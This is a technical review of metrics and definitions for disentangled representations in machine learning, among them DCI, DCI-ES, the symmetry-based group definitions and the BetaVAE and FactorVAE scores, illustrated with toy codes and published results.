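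Eastwood and Williams compared four models, each with ten code dimensions. The first, principal component analysis (PCA), is a linear method that finds the directions in which the pixels vary most. The second and third were an ordinary VAE and a β-VAE with β = 6. The fourth, InfoGAN, trains an image generator against a network that learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. Its objective also rewards the generator when another network can recover the code values from the generated picture.

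| Model | DCI-D, lasso | DCI-C, lasso | Error, lasso | DCI-D, forest | DCI-C, forest | Error, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

PCA came last on every score. For the other models, the results depend on the regressor. With lasso, InfoGAN clearly beats the β-VAE on DCI-D, by 0.75 to 0.66. With random forests its lead shrinks to 0.91 against 0.90, which is too small to mean much, especially as the paper gives no spread over repeated training runs. InfoGAN also has a lower error than the β-VAE with lasso (0.23 against 0.35), but a higher error with random forests (0.13 against 0.10).

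The scores showed differences that were hard to see. When the researchers varied one code dimension at a time and looked at the resulting pictures, the VAE, the β-VAE and InfoGAN all appeared highly disentangled. They had chosen the settings of the β-VAE and InfoGAN partly by eye.

Eastwood and Williams also tested whether the codes could cope with new combinations of factors, as a disentangled code should. Before training, they had removed about 21,000 images, roughly the red teapots seen from above. With random forests, the β-VAE's error rose from 0.10 on familiar combinations to 0.16 on new ones, while InfoGAN's rose from 0.13 to 0.31, even though InfoGAN had the highest DCI-D and DCI-C of the four models. Eastwood and Williams treated this test as a bonus and not as part of the framework, but it is an early sign that a code can come closer to the ideal by these scores and generalise worse.

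### Why the regressor changes the result

A linear regressor such as lasso can use only the information that a code stores in linear form. Nearly all of InfoGAN's advantage in lasso error came from the two angles. Its error was 0.48 for azimuth and 0.13 for elevation, compared with 0.80 and 0.41 for the β-VAE. For the three colours, the two models' errors differed by at most 0.04. With random forests, the β-VAE's azimuth error fell to 0.18, below InfoGAN's 0.25, and both models had an elevation error of 0.07. So the β-VAE had stored the angles at least as accurately as InfoGAN, but in a form that lasso could not use well.

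Eastwood and Williams conclude that the forest's error is probably the better measure of informativeness, because it depends less on how the code stores the information. They add that informativeness and disentanglement overlap when the regressor is weak, but would not overlap if the regressor had unlimited capacity.

This is reasonable if we want to know how much information a code contains. But it fits poorly with the ideal code, which only allows each factor to be rescaled. An encoder that stores the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 3, 0 and 2 departs from that ideal, but a forest can still learn the lookup table, and the code then receives perfect scores.

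The regressor also affects DCI-D and DCI-C, because it supplies the matrix. If we fit an unpenalised linear regressor to code C, then after scaling, the weight on the merged dimension equals its correlation with each factor, which is 4/√17 (about 0.97) for v1 and 1/√17 (about 0.24) for v2. The row becomes (0.8, 0.2) and DCI-D is 0.28, whereas it was 0 with mutual information.

A lasso penalty distorts the score further. It subtracts the same amount from both weights, stopping at zero, so a penalty of 0.25 removes v2's weight. DCI-D is then 1, a perfect score, even though the code packs both factors into one number. Eastwood and Williams would avoid this because they choose the penalty that gives the lowest error on separate validation images, but a different penalty can give the same code a different score. In *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024), the lasso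 coefficient strongly affected the DCI scores.

Real regressors show the same sensitivity. Carbonneau and colleagues built a code that stores each of four angles as a cosine and a sine, eight dimensions in all. Because two dimensions encode each angle, DCI-C should be 1 − log₈ 2, or about 0.67. Random forests gave 0.7, but lasso gave 1.0, as though only one dimension encoded each angle. Over a full turn, the cosine has no linear relation to the angle, so lasso, a linear regressor, relies mainly on the sine.

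Researchers have since used other regressors. Locatello and colleagues used gradient boosted trees, which are built one after another so that each corrects the errors of the previous ones. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) also uses them and labels the scores DCI-M, DCI-C and DCI-E, which mixes the two vocabularies. Because the regressors differ, two papers that report "DCI" may have computed different things, even if they used the same formulas for the last step.

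### Where the ideal is out of reach

Eastwood and Williams acknowledge that circular factors are a difficulty, because no single dimension can represent a full circle accurately. In their experiments, InfoGAN used three dimensions for the teapot's azimuth, two resembling a sine and a cosine and the third a step function. The β-VAE scored 0.28 for completeness on azimuth with random forests, the score of a factor spread evenly over about five of the ten dimensions. It scored between 0.67 and 0.97 on the other four factors. DCI-C therefore penalises a sensible way of representing angles, since even a perfect sine and cosine pair would score only 0.70 in a ten-dimensional code.

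The other difficulty is rotational symmetry, as in the example of size and brightness. A linear regressor recovers both factors exactly from the code rotated by 45 degrees, but it gives the two dimensions equal weight for each factor. DCI-D and DCI-C are therefore both 0, even though the prediction error, which measures informativeness, is at its best value of 0. Eastwood and Williams accept that only informativeness remains valid here, because the other two scores depend on an arbitrary rotation.

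One remedy would be to use the true factors to find the best rotation before computing the scores. Eastwood and Williams reject this because they want to evaluate models that will have no access to the factors when in use. Carbonneau and colleagues disagree and think a score should recognise separate factors along any set of axes. The choice depends on what the code is for. Someone who wants to read or adjust single dimensions needs the axes to line up with the factors, whereas a linear classifier can undo the rotation.

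### Ridgeway and Mozer's version

Ridgeway and Mozer found it encouraging that Eastwood and Williams had reached essentially the same three criteria under other names. But they preferred their own measures, partly because the DCI scores require choosing a lasso penalty or a tree depth. They base their modularity score on mutual information instead of a trained regressor, and they do not score compactness.

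To compute their explicitness score, they treat each value of a factor as a category and train a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to separate the observations with that value from all the others. They record the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random example with the value above a random example without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The score is the mean AUC over all values of all factors.

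This method can contradict the ideal of Eastwood and Williams, as the toy codes show. In code A, the exact copy, a linear classifier can pick out v1 = 0 or v1 = 3 because they lie at the ends of the line. It cannot isolate v1 = 1, which has other values on both sides, so the AUC is only 2/3. The same holds for v1 = 2 and for the middle values of v2, so code A scores 0.83. Code B, which splits v1 into bits a and b, scores higher than the exact copy, at 0.92, because the two bits put the four values of v1 at the corners of a square, where a straight line can cut off any one of them. Code C scores 0.71.

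Ridgeway and Mozer were aware of this effect. One of their sixteen small illustrative codes lines up a factor's four values along a single axis, and they mark it as modular and compact but not explicit. They argue that explicitness depends on what later stages of processing do with the code. Deep-learning systems usually pass it to a neural network that computes weighted sums, which makes linear separability a natural test for categories. A continuous factor would need another test, such as the linear regression of Eastwood and Williams. The two accounts list the same properties but sometimes differ on which codes have them.

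Both groups insist on separate scores. Ridgeway and Mozer trained β-VAEs on pictures of video-game characters that varied in seven factors, including hair, armour and weapon. As they increased β, modularity improved but explicitness got worse, a trade-off that a single combined score could have hidden.

### What DCI-ES adds

In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) measured the dependence on the regressor, which they call a probe, by how much capacity it needs. Capacity here means how complicated a rule the probe can learn. A linear probe can easily read a slightly noisy copy of the factors, but no probe can remove the noise. Raw pixels contain nearly all the information about the factors but need a high-capacity probe. A linear probe can recover every factor from an even linear mixture, in which every dimension contains every factor equally, but the mixture's DCI-D is 0.

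To measure this, they train a series of probes with increasing capacities κ₁ to κ_T and plot the prediction loss against capacity. For random forests, the capacity can be the maximum depth of the trees. The explicitness score for a factor is

E = 1 − A / [½(κ_T − κ₁)(ℓ_b − ℓ*)].

Here A is the area between the code's loss curve and the lowest loss it reaches. The loss ℓ_b is a baseline, such as the loss from always guessing the average, and ℓ* is the best possible loss, usually 0. The denominator is the area of the triangle under a straight line from the baseline to the best loss.

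For example, take capacities 1, 2 and 3, a baseline loss of 1 and a best loss of 0. If a code's losses are 0.6, 0.2 and 0, the area is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, the denominator is 1, and E is 0.5. If the losses are 1, 0.5 and 0, E is 0. A noisy copy with a loss of 0.1 at every capacity has no area above its own minimum, so E is 1, while its informativeness is 0.9. (Informativeness in DCI-ES is 1 minus the loss, so that higher is better.)

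Explicitness means little without informativeness, because the area is measured from the code's own lowest loss. A constant code contains no information, so its loss equals the baseline at every capacity and its explicitness is 1.

The other new score is size, S = K/L, the number of factors divided by the number of code dimensions. It matters because longer codes tend to do better on the other measures. Eastwood and colleagues trained autoencoders on MPI3D, which has seven factors. Going from ten code dimensions to 500 raised informativeness from 0.99 to 1.0 and explicitness from 0.72 to 0.93, but lowered S from 0.7 to 0.01.

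They also computed DCI-D and DCI-C with small neural networks as probes. Such networks have no built-in importance scores, so they used SAGE, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to predictive performance on average. The table gives some of the results on MPI3D.

| Code | Probe | DCI-D | DCI-C | Informativeness | Explicitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear mixture of factors | neural network | 0.13 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
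| Linear mixture of factors | random forest | 0.17 | 0.21 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| VAE | neural network | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| VAE | random forest | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| β-VAE | neural network | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| β-VAE | random forest | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Raw pixels | neural network | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Raw pixels | random forest | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

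The β-VAE separates the factors much better than the VAE, but its explicitness is about the same with neural-network probes, which supports reporting the two properties separately. The linear mixture is perfectly explicit for a neural network but less so for a forest, because the forest's trees split on one dimension at a time and handle mixtures badly. Probes therefore differ in kind as well as in power, and can't be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong.

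The raw pixels are the most awkward case. Their DCI-D is about half the β-VAE's with a neural network but more than twice the β-VAE's with random forests, even though few people would call an unprocessed image more disentangled than a β-VAE's code. The forests may rely on different pixels for different factors, which is easy with thousands to choose from.

Explicitness also depends on how we measure capacity. For neural networks, Eastwood and colleagues count the parameters beyond those of a linear probe. A linear probe on a longer code already has more parameters, which partly explains why long codes look more explicit. When they switched between a logarithmic and a linear capacity scale, the scores changed but the ranking stayed essentially the same, except for raw pixels with neural-network probes.

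### The link to identifiability

Eastwood and colleagues connect perfect scores to the classes of allowed changes in identifiability theory. They assume that every variable has variance one, so rescaling can only flip a sign. If the lowest-capacity probe is linear, the results are:

| Perfect scores | The code recovers the factors up to |
|---|---|
| DCI-D, DCI-C, informativeness and explicitness | order and sign |
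| DCI-D, DCI-C and informativeness | order and an invertible function of each factor |
| Informativeness and explicitness | an invertible linear mixture |

The proof of the first two rows is short. A DCI-D of 1 means each row of R has only one nonzero entry, and a DCI-C of 1 means the same for each column. If the code has as many dimensions as there are factors, R then pairs dimensions and factors one to one. Perfect informativeness means the probe recovers the factors exactly, so inverting it gives each code dimension as a function of a single factor. If the probe is linear, that function can only flip the sign.

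In this setting, the condition on DCI-C is redundant. Every factor needs at least one dimension, and because there are as many dimensions as factors, no factor can have two unless another has none. Carbonneau and colleagues likewise note that modularity then implies compactness, but that compactness does not imply modularity, as in code C.

The theorem also requires that a dimension's importance be zero exactly when the probe ignores it. SAGE may violate this, because a dimension that helps on some images and hurts on others can have an average contribution of zero. Random forests meet the condition, but the nonlinear result also requires invertible functions, and random forests are not invertible. So the nonlinear guarantee does not strictly cover the probes in the paper's own experiments. It also applies only to perfect scores, so a DCI-D of 0.9 carries no guarantee. Eastwood and colleagues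 suggest a more modest use, treating the score furthest below 1 as a clue to what went wrong.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, used the scores in this way on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They tested sparse autoencoders, which turn a model's internal activations into a longer code with only a few active entries at a time. The factors were four labelled properties of sentences: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were all high, but completeness was low. Most code dimensions responded to one property, but each property was spread over many dimensions, and simple classifiers generally needed about ten dimensions before their accuracy levelled off. This clearly departs from Eastwood and Williams's ideal, but Ridgeway and Mozer would not count it as a failure of disentanglement.

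## What do Higgins and colleagues define?

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) starts from transformations that change one aspect of the world and leave the rest alone, whereas Eastwood and Williams need a list of the factors before they can score a code. For example, moving an apple changes its position but not its colour, while painting it changes only its colour. In a disentangled code, moving the apple should therefore change one part of the code, and painting it should change another.

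The idea comes from physics, where a symmetry is a transformation that preserves some property of an object. In 1962 Murray Gell-Mann used the symmetries of known particles to predict a new particle, the Ω⁻, which experimenters found two years later. Higgins and colleagues hoped that machine learning would also benefit from studying transformations instead of objects.

### Groups, actions and equivariance

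Their running example is a grid world with N columns and N rows. One object sits on the grid and can move left, right, up or down. Its colour can also step forwards or backwards through a ring of N hues. The edges of the grid wrap around, so if N is 6 and the columns are numbered 0 to 5, one step right from column 5 leads to column 0.

The horizontal moves form a group, which is a set of transformations that includes doing nothing, the result of doing any two members in a row, and an inverse that undoes each member. This group has six members, the shifts by 0 to 5 columns. A shift by 4 followed by a shift by 3 equals a shift by 1, and a shift by 2 undoes a shift by 4. It is called the cyclic group of order 6, or C₆.

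The whole grid world has 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 transformations, each a triple such as "two right, one up, three hues forward". To combine two triples, we combine their horizontal, vertical and colour entries separately. A group with this structure is called the direct product of the smaller groups, and we write it as G = Gx × Gy × Gc. In a direct product, members of different subgroups commute, meaning that their order makes no difference. For example, moving right and then changing colour has the same result as doing the two in the opposite order.

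A group action is a rule for where each transformation in a group takes each member of a set. The same group can act on several sets. For example, the shifts act on states of the world, and they can also act on codes if we have a rule for how each shift changes a code.

Let f be the map from world states to codes, which first renders the image and then encodes it. It is equivariant if

f(g·w) = g·f(w)

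for every transformation g and every state w. On the left, we move the object and then encode the new image. On the right, we encode the old image and then apply the rule for changing codes. Equivariance means that both routes lead to the same code.

### The three conditions

Suppose that the world's symmetry group is a direct product G = G₁ × … × Gₙ. Higgins and colleagues call a code disentangled with respect to this decomposition if it meets three conditions:

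1. The group G acts on the code space Z.
2. The map f from world states to codes is equivariant.
3. The code space splits into parts Z₁, …, Zₙ, and only the subgroup Gᵢ changes the part Zᵢ.

With two subgroups, the split means that (g₁, g₂)·(z₁, z₂) = (g₁·z₁, g₂·z₂). In a linear disentangled representation, every transformation must also multiply the code by a matrix. Higgins and colleagues expect an agent to learn the effects of its moves more efficiently from such a code.

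Whether a code counts as disentangled depends on how we are allowed to split the code space into parts. Code C from the toy example packs two four-valued factors into the number 4v1 + v2. If we treat its 16 values as labels, we can arrange them in a table with a row for each value of v1 and a column for each value of v2. Changing v1 then affects only the row, so the code passes, and so would any code that gives every state its own label. When the code space is a vector space, Higgins and colleagues prevent this by requiring the parts to be subspaces, such as lines or planes through the origin. Code C fails this stricter test because both factors move the code along the same line. Code B, which represents v1 with two bits, passes because the plane of the two bits can serve as one part.

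Equivariance can fail when different states look alike. If an object is hidden behind a screen, several positions produce the same image and therefore the same code. Moving the object one step might bring it into view if it started in one of these positions but not in another, so no rule for changing codes can be right for both. Higgins and colleagues reply that an agent can often tell such states apart by looking from another angle.

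### The grid world as three rotations

For the grid world, Higgins and colleagues give a linear disentangled code explicitly:

f(x, y, c) = (e^(2πix/N), e^(2πiy/N), e^(2πic/N)).

Each entry is a complex number on a circle of radius 1. With N = 6, column 0 lies at an angle of 0 degrees, column 1 at 60 degrees and column 5 at 300 degrees. A step right multiplies the first entry by e^(2πi/6), which rotates it by 60 degrees, and leaves the other two entries unchanged. A step right from column 5 rotates the first entry to 360 degrees, the same point as 0 degrees, so the code wraps around as the grid does.

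We can also write each complex number as a pair of real numbers, the cosine and sine of its angle. The code then has six dimensions, and a step right changes the first pair (p, q) to (0.5p − 0.87q, 0.87p + 0.5q). This is the sine and cosine code that Ridgeway and Mozer had used to argue against compactness.

The plain list (x, y, c) also meets the three conditions, but not the linear version. The rule for a step right is "add 1, except that 5 becomes 0", which no matrix can do. On a single real dimension, a linear rule can only multiply by a constant a. Six steps right must return the code to its starting value, so a⁶ = 1 and a is 1 or −1. The code therefore either never changes or alternates between two values.

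Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, conclude that a linear code for two cyclic positions needs four dimensions, and that any two-dimensional one must be constant. They overlook multiplication by −1 in their proof. On a grid with an even number of rows and columns, the code ((−1)^x, (−1)^y) is linear, disentangled and not constant, although it records only whether each coordinate is odd or even. Telling all the positions apart still takes four dimensions.

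### What a trained model learned

Higgins and colleagues trained CCI-VAE, which Locatello and colleagues call AnnealedVAE, on images of the grid world. It learned f(x, y, c) ≈ (λ₁x, λ₂y, λ₃c), where the λs are constants. Each kind of move changed its own dimension, and the order of the moves made no difference.

The learned code fell short of the ideal one in two ways. A step right added a constant to the first dimension, which is not a linear operation, because multiplying by a matrix always maps zero to zero. The code also lost the cyclic structure, placing columns 0 and 5 at opposite ends of a line although they are neighbours in the grid world. Higgins and colleagues judged the fit from plots and reported no score.

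A code that loses the cycle can still satisfy the non-linear definition, because the rule for changing codes may include a jump at the edge. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained a similar model on a two-dimensional cyclic world, then trained a second network to predict how each move changes the code. The second network reproduced the jumps, but the encoder had learned only the object's ordinary coordinates, up to a scaling factor, which earlier models already aimed to learn. The linear definition is stricter, and most later work focuses on it.

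### What the definition accepts

Higgins and colleagues allow a part to have any number of dimensions, so they do not require compactness. They also do not require the parts to line up with the axes of the code. In the example of size and brightness rotated by 45 degrees, a change in size moves the code along one diagonal and a change in brightness moves it along the other. The diagonals are separate subspaces, so the rotated code is disentangled under the Higgins definition, even though its DCI-D is 0.

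More generally, if a code keeps each factor in its own dimensions, multiplying it by any invertible matrix gives another code that satisfies the definition.

A code that contains no information also satisfies the definition. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues prove that a constant code satisfies even the linear version, for every decomposition, because each transformation can act on the code by leaving it unchanged. The three conditions do not require a disentangled representation to capture all the factors, although Higgins and colleagues write that it should.

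Quessard, Barrett and Clements (2020), in *Learning Disentangled Representations and Group Structure of Dynamical Environments*, add the requirement that each subgroup have some effect on its own part of the code space. This still allows an encoder that always outputs zero, because rotating zero has no effect. A simpler fix is to require different world states to have different codes, which corresponds to Zhang and Sugiyama's explicitness condition.

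### Why 3D rotation does not split into three

For objects that rotate in three dimensions, the definition does not allow a separate part of the code for rotation about each of the x, y and z axes, although that division seems natural. This is because rotations about different axes do not commute, so their order matters. Suppose an arrow points straight up, along the z axis. If we turn it by 90 degrees about the x axis and then by 90 degrees about the y axis, it ends up along the y axis. If we make the same two turns in the opposite order, it ends up along the x axis.

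In a direct product, members of different subgroups always commute. Rotations about different axes generally don't, so the group of 3D rotations is not the direct product of rotations about three axes. A disentangled representation must therefore keep orientation in one part that all the rotations can change. It can still separate orientation from colour, because rotating an object and changing its colour commute.

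Earlier researchers had often treated such angles as separate factors. Eastwood and Williams, for example, scored the azimuth and elevation of their teapot separately. A renderer can have one setting for each, and changing one does not change the other. But the teapot's elevation ran only from 0 to 90 degrees. At 90 degrees, it cannot be raised by another 10, so these changes do not form a group and the definition does not apply to them.

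### Who chooses the decomposition?

Higgins and colleagues define disentanglement only relative to a decomposition of the group, and most groups have several. The grid world's group can be written as Gx × Gy × Gc or as Gp × Gc, where Gp contains all changes of position. A code that numbers the 36 cells from 0 to 35 in one dimension and stores the colour in another is disentangled under the second decomposition but not the first. Higgins and colleagues see this dependence on the decomposition as an advantage, because some tasks need less detail than others.

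Finer decompositions are sometimes possible. With six columns, we can replace the column number with two facts: whether it is odd or even, and its remainder after division by 3. A move of three columns changes only the first fact, and a move of two columns changes only the second. Four columns can't be split this way, although Higgins and colleagues use N = 4 as their example. The group would have to be a product of two groups of order 2, in which doing any move twice leads back to the start, but moving one column right twice on a ring of four ends two columns away.

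Other decompositions mix changes that people would keep apart. The moves "next hue" and "one step right and next hue" together generate all changes of column and colour, just as horizontal and diagonal moves can reach any point on a plane.

Higgins and colleagues call such decompositions possible but not "natural". They assume that the structure of the world favours a natural one and that an agent can find it by acting. For instance, by handling objects under gravity, an agent could learn to separate vertical movement from horizontal movement. They leave the search to future work and assume that a useful decomposition is given. What counts as a factor therefore remains open and now depends on which subgroups are used. The choice of subgroups is easier to investigate, though, because an agent can try out transformations and observe what they change.

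### Learning from moves

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues argue that interaction is necessary. For example, an agent might move through a cycle of three colours that runs red, green, blue in one world and red, blue, green in another. Both worlds can produce the same set of still images, so the agent cannot tell from the images alone what a move does. It needs transitions, each consisting of an image, a move and the next image.

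Their theorem concerns a code together with its rule for moves, so it does not show that an encoder trained on still images must be entangled. An encoder that keeps colour in a part of its own is disentangled in both worlds, with a different rule for the step in each. The order of the colours matters more in the linear version. Suppose a code places red, green, blue and yellow on a circle at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, but the world's cycle runs red, blue, green, yellow. No matrix can represent this step, because any matrix that takes red to its opposite, blue, also takes blue back to red, while the world goes on to green.

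To learn a linear code, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues built Forward-VAE, which trains the encoder together with one matrix per move. Besides the usual VAE terms, the training objective penalises the squared difference between the code predicted by the move's matrix, A·z_t, and the code of the next image, z_(t+1). In the two-dimensional cyclic world, the learned matrices came close to the ideal rotations, with a mean squared difference of around 0.0001. However, they had decided in advance which two of the four dimensions each move could change. When they let every entry of the matrices vary, the code was still linear but mixed the two coordinates, so transitions alone were not enough to separate them.

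They also tested whether such codes help a random forest predict which move led from one code to the next. The linear code did best with shallow trees and the non-linear one with scarce data. With enough data and deep enough trees, every code reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy, including one from an ordinary autoencoder. They describe the advantage as not very substantial.

Quessard and colleagues' method works without being given the group. They represent each move as a product of rotations, one for every pair of code dimensions, and learn the angles. In training, the model encodes one image, applies the matrices for the next five moves in turn, decodes after each move and compares the results with the real images. To encourage each move to rotate as few planes as possible, a penalty adds up the squares of all the move's angles except the largest.

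On a 10 by 10 cyclic grid, the model learned a four-dimensional code. With the penalty, up and down rotated one plane by 36 degrees in opposite directions, and left and right did the same in a separate plane. Without the penalty, the model still learned the cyclic structure but mixed the dimensions. A second test is probably the clearest demonstration of what transitions add. The researchers replaced each image with a list of 100 numbers, all zero except for a 1 at the object's cell, so that every pair of positions looked equally different. Two VAEs trained only on still observations found no structure, while the researchers' own method recovered the grid from the moves.

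They also trained the model on a teapot with six rotation moves and two moves that changed the background colour. It used three dimensions for all the rotations and two others for colour, as the definition requires. On a 5 by 5 grid, codes learned with the penalty predicted long sequences of moves better than codes learned without it. However, the method scales poorly because a code with n dimensions needs n(n − 1)/2 angles for each move, which is 6 angles for 4 dimensions and 4,950 for 100.

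### A score for the linear version

Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, turned the linear definition into a score. Suppose we make every image xₙ by applying a known transformation gₙ to one base image. If the code is equivariant, we can undo each transformation in the code space, and all the codes will land on the same point. The score measures how far they spread:

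(1/N) Σₙ ‖ρ(gₙ)⁻¹·h(xₙ) − M‖².

Here N is the number of images, h is the encoder, ρ(gₙ) is the matrix for transformation gₙ, and M is the average of the points after undoing the transformations. The full score, D_LSBD, is the lowest value over all sets of matrices that meet the linear definition. Zero is perfect, and higher is worse.

With the circular code for four colours, the spread is 0 in the world whose cycle matches the code, because undoing the quarter turns brings every colour back to red. In the world whose cycle runs red, blue, green, yellow, undoing quarter turns sends the four codes to 0, 90, −90 and 0 degrees, for a spread of 0.75. Half turns fit slightly better and are the best rotation, with a spread of 0.5.

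Searching through all possible matrices is hard, so Tonnaer and colleagues offer a shortcut for factors that run in a circle. For each factor, they hold the others fixed, average the code over all values of that factor and subtract the average. They keep the two directions in which the remainder varies most, try rotations at different whole-number speeds and record the smallest spread. The final score is the average of these spreads over the factors.

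The shortcut scores each factor separately, so it does not test whether different factors use different planes. For example, the code (cos θ₁ + cos θ₂, sin θ₁ + sin θ₂) adds two circular factors in one plane. For the first factor, subtracting the average leaves (cos θ₁, sin θ₁), which fits a rotation perfectly, and the same is true of the second factor. The shortcut therefore gives a perfect 0, even though both factors change the same two numbers and swapping their values leaves the code unchanged.

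Tonnaer and colleagues tested the score on three sets of images with two circular factors each, such as a rotating aeroplane that also changes hue, and on two sets of rotating objects. The VAE, β-VAE, FactorVAE and similar models did not score well on any of them. The researchers' own model, LSBD-VAE, did much better. It trains on the same measure of spread and requires the group to be specified in advance, but it needs only a limited number of labelled transformations. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair to models that make no use of a group.

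Codes that did well on D_LSBD also did well on several older scores, including DCI-D, but not on MIG and SAP. Those two reward codes that concentrate each factor in one dimension, so they penalise the sine and cosine pairs that are ideal under the linear definition. Other codes did well on older scores but not on D_LSBD.

### Worlds that do not form a group

Many ordinary actions are not symmetries. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues give the example of eating an item, which the agent may be unable to undo. In *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2023; published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2025) show that an agent's actions form a group exactly when every action is available in every state and has a single inverse that works from every state.

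A single wall is enough to break these conditions. In a cyclic 2 by 2 grid without walls, every sequence of moves has one of four effects: stay, change column, change row, or change both. Dean and colleagues placed a wall between two neighbouring cells and let an agent that walks into it stay where it is. A step left then no longer always undoes a step right, because an agent just left of the wall stays in place when it steps right and moves to a new cell when it then steps left. The number of distinct effects rises from 4 to 26, and they no longer form a group, even though the agent can always get back to where it was. If the agent cannot choose the blocked move at all, there are 59 distinct effects.

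Dean and colleagues use category theory to extend equivariance and disentanglement to worlds where actions may lack inverses or be unavailable in some places. This fits well with the work of Zhang and Sugiyama, who treat the product as the core of disentanglement and groups as only one setting for it. But Dean and colleagues offer a mathematical framework and don't train an encoder to learn these codes.

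Opperman, Alonso and Mondragón (2026) apply a related idea in *Groupoid-Based Internal State Representations for Reinforcement Learning with Local Symmetries*. A groupoid is like a group, except that each transformation applies only from certain starting points. Their agent treats two states as equivalent if the available actions, their results and the rewards match locally, even if the rest of the environment differs. It learned faster than standard Q-learning, a basic method for learning from rewards, in large or dense environments with many partial symmetries. This supports using local symmetries, but the experiments compare reinforcement learning methods and do not measure disentanglement.

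Other recent work still uses groups but applies them to only part of the code. *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* (2025) combines symmetric and non-symmetric features. For each action, the researchers specify which coordinates should stay the same, and the training objective penalises any change in them. *Learning Group Actions In Disentangled Latent Image Representations* (2025) instead has the model learn which part of the code a transformation should change.

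### Why factor-based scores are still the norm

The main obstacle is probably the information the definition requires. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) calls the definition convincing and principled, but objects that unsupervised methods have no access to the true factors on which the group acts. Such methods therefore enforce only some of the definition's consequences, such as that transformations commute and that repeating one eventually leads back to the start. These properties don't single out the natural decomposition, since in the grid world "next hue" and "one step right and next hue" both have them.

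D_LSBD does not remove this obstacle, because its users must know the group and which transformation produced each image. Its practical version also covers only circular factors. DCI and similar scores need only a table of factor values, which every synthetic benchmark supplies. Tonnaer and colleagues call having to know the group a relatively strong assumption that limits how widely people can use their training method, although they expect that experts can often supply this knowledge.

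The methods have also been hard to transfer. Tonnaer and colleagues reproduced Forward-VAE's good results in its original environment, where its D_LSBD was 0.012, but could not get reasonable results on their own images. Quessard and colleagues' method worked fairly well on three of their five data sets and poorly on the other two.

Finally, the standard benchmarks do not suit the definition. In dSprites, for example, size and position each have a minimum and a maximum. Tonnaer and colleagues left out the data sets that Locatello and colleagues had used because they "lack a clear underlying group structure", so their experiments cannot show how D_LSBD would rank the thousands of models already trained and scored on those data sets.

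## How do the main scores turn a code into a number?

Eastwood and Williams compute their scores by training predictors, filling in a relation matrix and measuring the entropy of its rows and columns. Carbonneau and colleagues sort disentanglement scores into three families by how they gather evidence. Intervention-based scores measure which code dimensions change when some factors are held fixed and the others vary. Predictor-based scores use a regressor or classifier trained to recover the factors from the code. Information-based scores estimate the mutual information between code dimensions and factors.

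| Family | Main scores | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention-based | BetaVAE score, FactorVAE score, IRS | No assumption about how the code stores a factor | Many images and several settings |
| Predictor-based | DCI scores, SAP, Ridgeway and Mozer's explicitness score | Handles continuous and categorical factors | Results depend on the predictor and its tuning |
| Information-based | MIG, Modularity score | Few settings, and no assumption about how the code stores a factor | Mutual information is hard to estimate |

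Locatello and colleagues use only two groups, because most predictor-based and information-based scores start from a relation matrix and intervention-based scores do not. We have to look at the calculations to see which property a score measures, because neither grouping shows this, and the three toy codes make the calculations easier to follow. Code A copies the factors v1 and v2. Code B, "split", stores the two bits of v1 in separate dimensions, a and b. Code C, "merged", stores both factors in its first dimension as 4v1 + v2, and its second dimension is constant.

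### Holding a factor fixed

Higgins and colleagues introduced the BetaVAE score together with the β-VAE. It tests whether a classifier can tell from the codes which factor the researcher held fixed. Locatello and colleagues make each example for the classifier as follows:

1. Choose a factor at random, and a value for it.
2. Draw two batches of 64 images. Every image has the chosen value, and all other factors vary freely.
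3. Encode the images, pair each code in one batch with a code in the other, and take the absolute difference in every dimension.
4. Average the 64 differences. The result is one number per code dimension, and its label is the index of the fixed factor.

A linear classifier trains on 10,000 of these examples, and the score is its accuracy on 5,000 new ones. If a dimension encodes only the fixed factor, its average difference is zero, so the classifier can learn to identify the factor by which dimension is zero.

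In code B, fixing v1 gives average differences of about (0, 0, 1.25), and fixing v2 gives about (0.5, 0.5, 0). The classifier separates these easily, so code B scores 1. Code C also scores 1, even though both factors share one dimension. Fixing v1 gives that dimension an average difference of 1.25, because only v2 varies. Fixing v2 gives 5, because each step in v1 moves the code by 4. A threshold between the two values identifies the fixed factor almost every time.

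Kim and Mnih designed the FactorVAE score to give the classifier much less information. They draw a single batch with one factor fixed, divide each dimension by its standard deviation over the whole data set, and find the dimension that varies least within the batch. The classifier receives only that dimension's index. It predicts the factor most often paired with that index in training, so it has no settings to tune.

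For code B, the least variable dimension is a or b when v1 stays fixed, and the third dimension when v2 stays fixed. Each index corresponds to one factor, so the accuracy is 1, even though code B spreads v1 over two dimensions. In code C, the merged dimension is the only live one, so it is selected whichever factor stays fixed. The classifier's accuracy is therefore 0.5, the chance level for two factors. On these codes, the FactorVAE score rewards modularity and is unaffected by compactness.

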